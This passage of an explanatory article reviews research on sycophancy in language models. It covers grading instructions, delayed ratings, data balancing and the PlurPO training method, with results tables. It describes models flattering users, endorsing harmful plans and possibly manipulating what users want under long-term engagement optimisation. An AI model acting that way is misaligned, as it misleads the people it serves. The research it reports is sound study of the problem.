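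When a language model serves as the third party, its instructions can reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of these instructions rewarded agreement outright, and those for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 20 such sets of instructions and with 20 that favoured the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first group and 36.9% with the second, compared with 37.9% under neutral instructions. The effect was small even though the team had chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy.

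### Delayed ratings and long-term satisfaction

A developer could also ask for ratings later, when users know how the advice turned out. Williams and colleagues explain that immediate ratings can mislead because users may approve of an answer before its harmful effects appear. For example, a traveller with a false booking confirmation would discover the lie at the airport. In the study of Claude conversations described earlier, thumbs-up rates were below average where users had already acted on distorted judgments. That pattern supports the idea, but the study didn't test training on delayed ratings.

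Time alone may not change the user's mind. Someone who never apologised to a friend after a chatbot took their side may still believe the friend was at fault. Their rating would become more accurate only if something showed them otherwise. Fewer people are also likely to answer a survey a month later, and those who do may be unusual, which brings back selection bias. Asking users to check specific facts, such as whether the booking existed or the code still worked, would probably help more than asking whether they still liked the answer.

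Long-term satisfaction has similar problems if a company measures it by whether people return. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had increased daily returns in the A/B test, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot. Optimising over longer periods could also make manipulation more effective, because the model would have more chances to influence what users want. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to show this effect. OpenAI gave no results when it announced its shift towards long-term satisfaction.

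### Balancing the data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and balancing the data so that valid claims don't dominate the examples. In the calculation at the start of this section, users were right 90% of the time, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish right beliefs from wrong ones learned to favour agreement. Giving right and wrong beliefs equal total weight would reduce the agreeing answer's win rate from 90% to 50% and remove that preference.

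Balancing works less well if the labels are biased. If 60% of the labels on mistaken beliefs favour agreement, balancing only lowers the overall win rate of agreeing answers from 96% to 80%. The team proposes balancing as a remedy but hasn't tested it by training a model.

### Pluralistic preference optimisation

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (October 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues start from the idea that personal advice also affects people who aren't in the conversation. Their method, PlurPO, uses a language model to represent those people. If an academic asks whether to have an AI write a peer review, the model lists people with a stake in the decision, such as the researchers whose paper is under review, and keeps the three most relevant.

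It then produces ten varied answers and predicts whether each of those people, and the user, would accept or veto each answer. An answer that everyone accepts becomes the chosen response in a preference pair, and one that anyone vetoes becomes the rejected response. Training uses a variant of DPO and repeats the process for several rounds. A single veto is enough to reject a flattering answer, even if three others would accept it. But if every answer is vetoed, the prompt yields no training pairs.

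The researchers tested PlurPO on four families of language models:

| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from people's rate of endorsing users, general advice | 17.8% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Endorsement of plans to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Clearing a user whom Reddit judged at fault | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clearing both sides when each tells its own story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

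The endorsement rates count only answers that explicitly approve or criticise. On plans to cause harm, the main model in the study, Qwen3-8B, did one or the other in 16% of answers before training and 86% afterwards. If the average rates in the table applied to it, explicit approval would fall only from about 5% to 3% of all answers, while explicit criticism would rise from about 10% to 83%. The model would mostly have learned to object instead of taking no position, which is still useful because people can take silence for approval. A model that the researchers trained to be neutral rarely took a position, and it often accepted the user's framing and validated their feelings.

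PlurPO also made the model more likely to blame users whom people on Reddit had judged not to be at fault. The simulated stakeholders may reproduce stereotypes, and the targets come largely from the opinions of Reddit users. The team tuned the method to match human endorsement rates on a separate set of questions, and a language model graded the results. They didn't test how the trained model affected people. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that users would rate its answers lower than the original model's, so a company that chose between the two by counting likes would probably keep the more flattering original.
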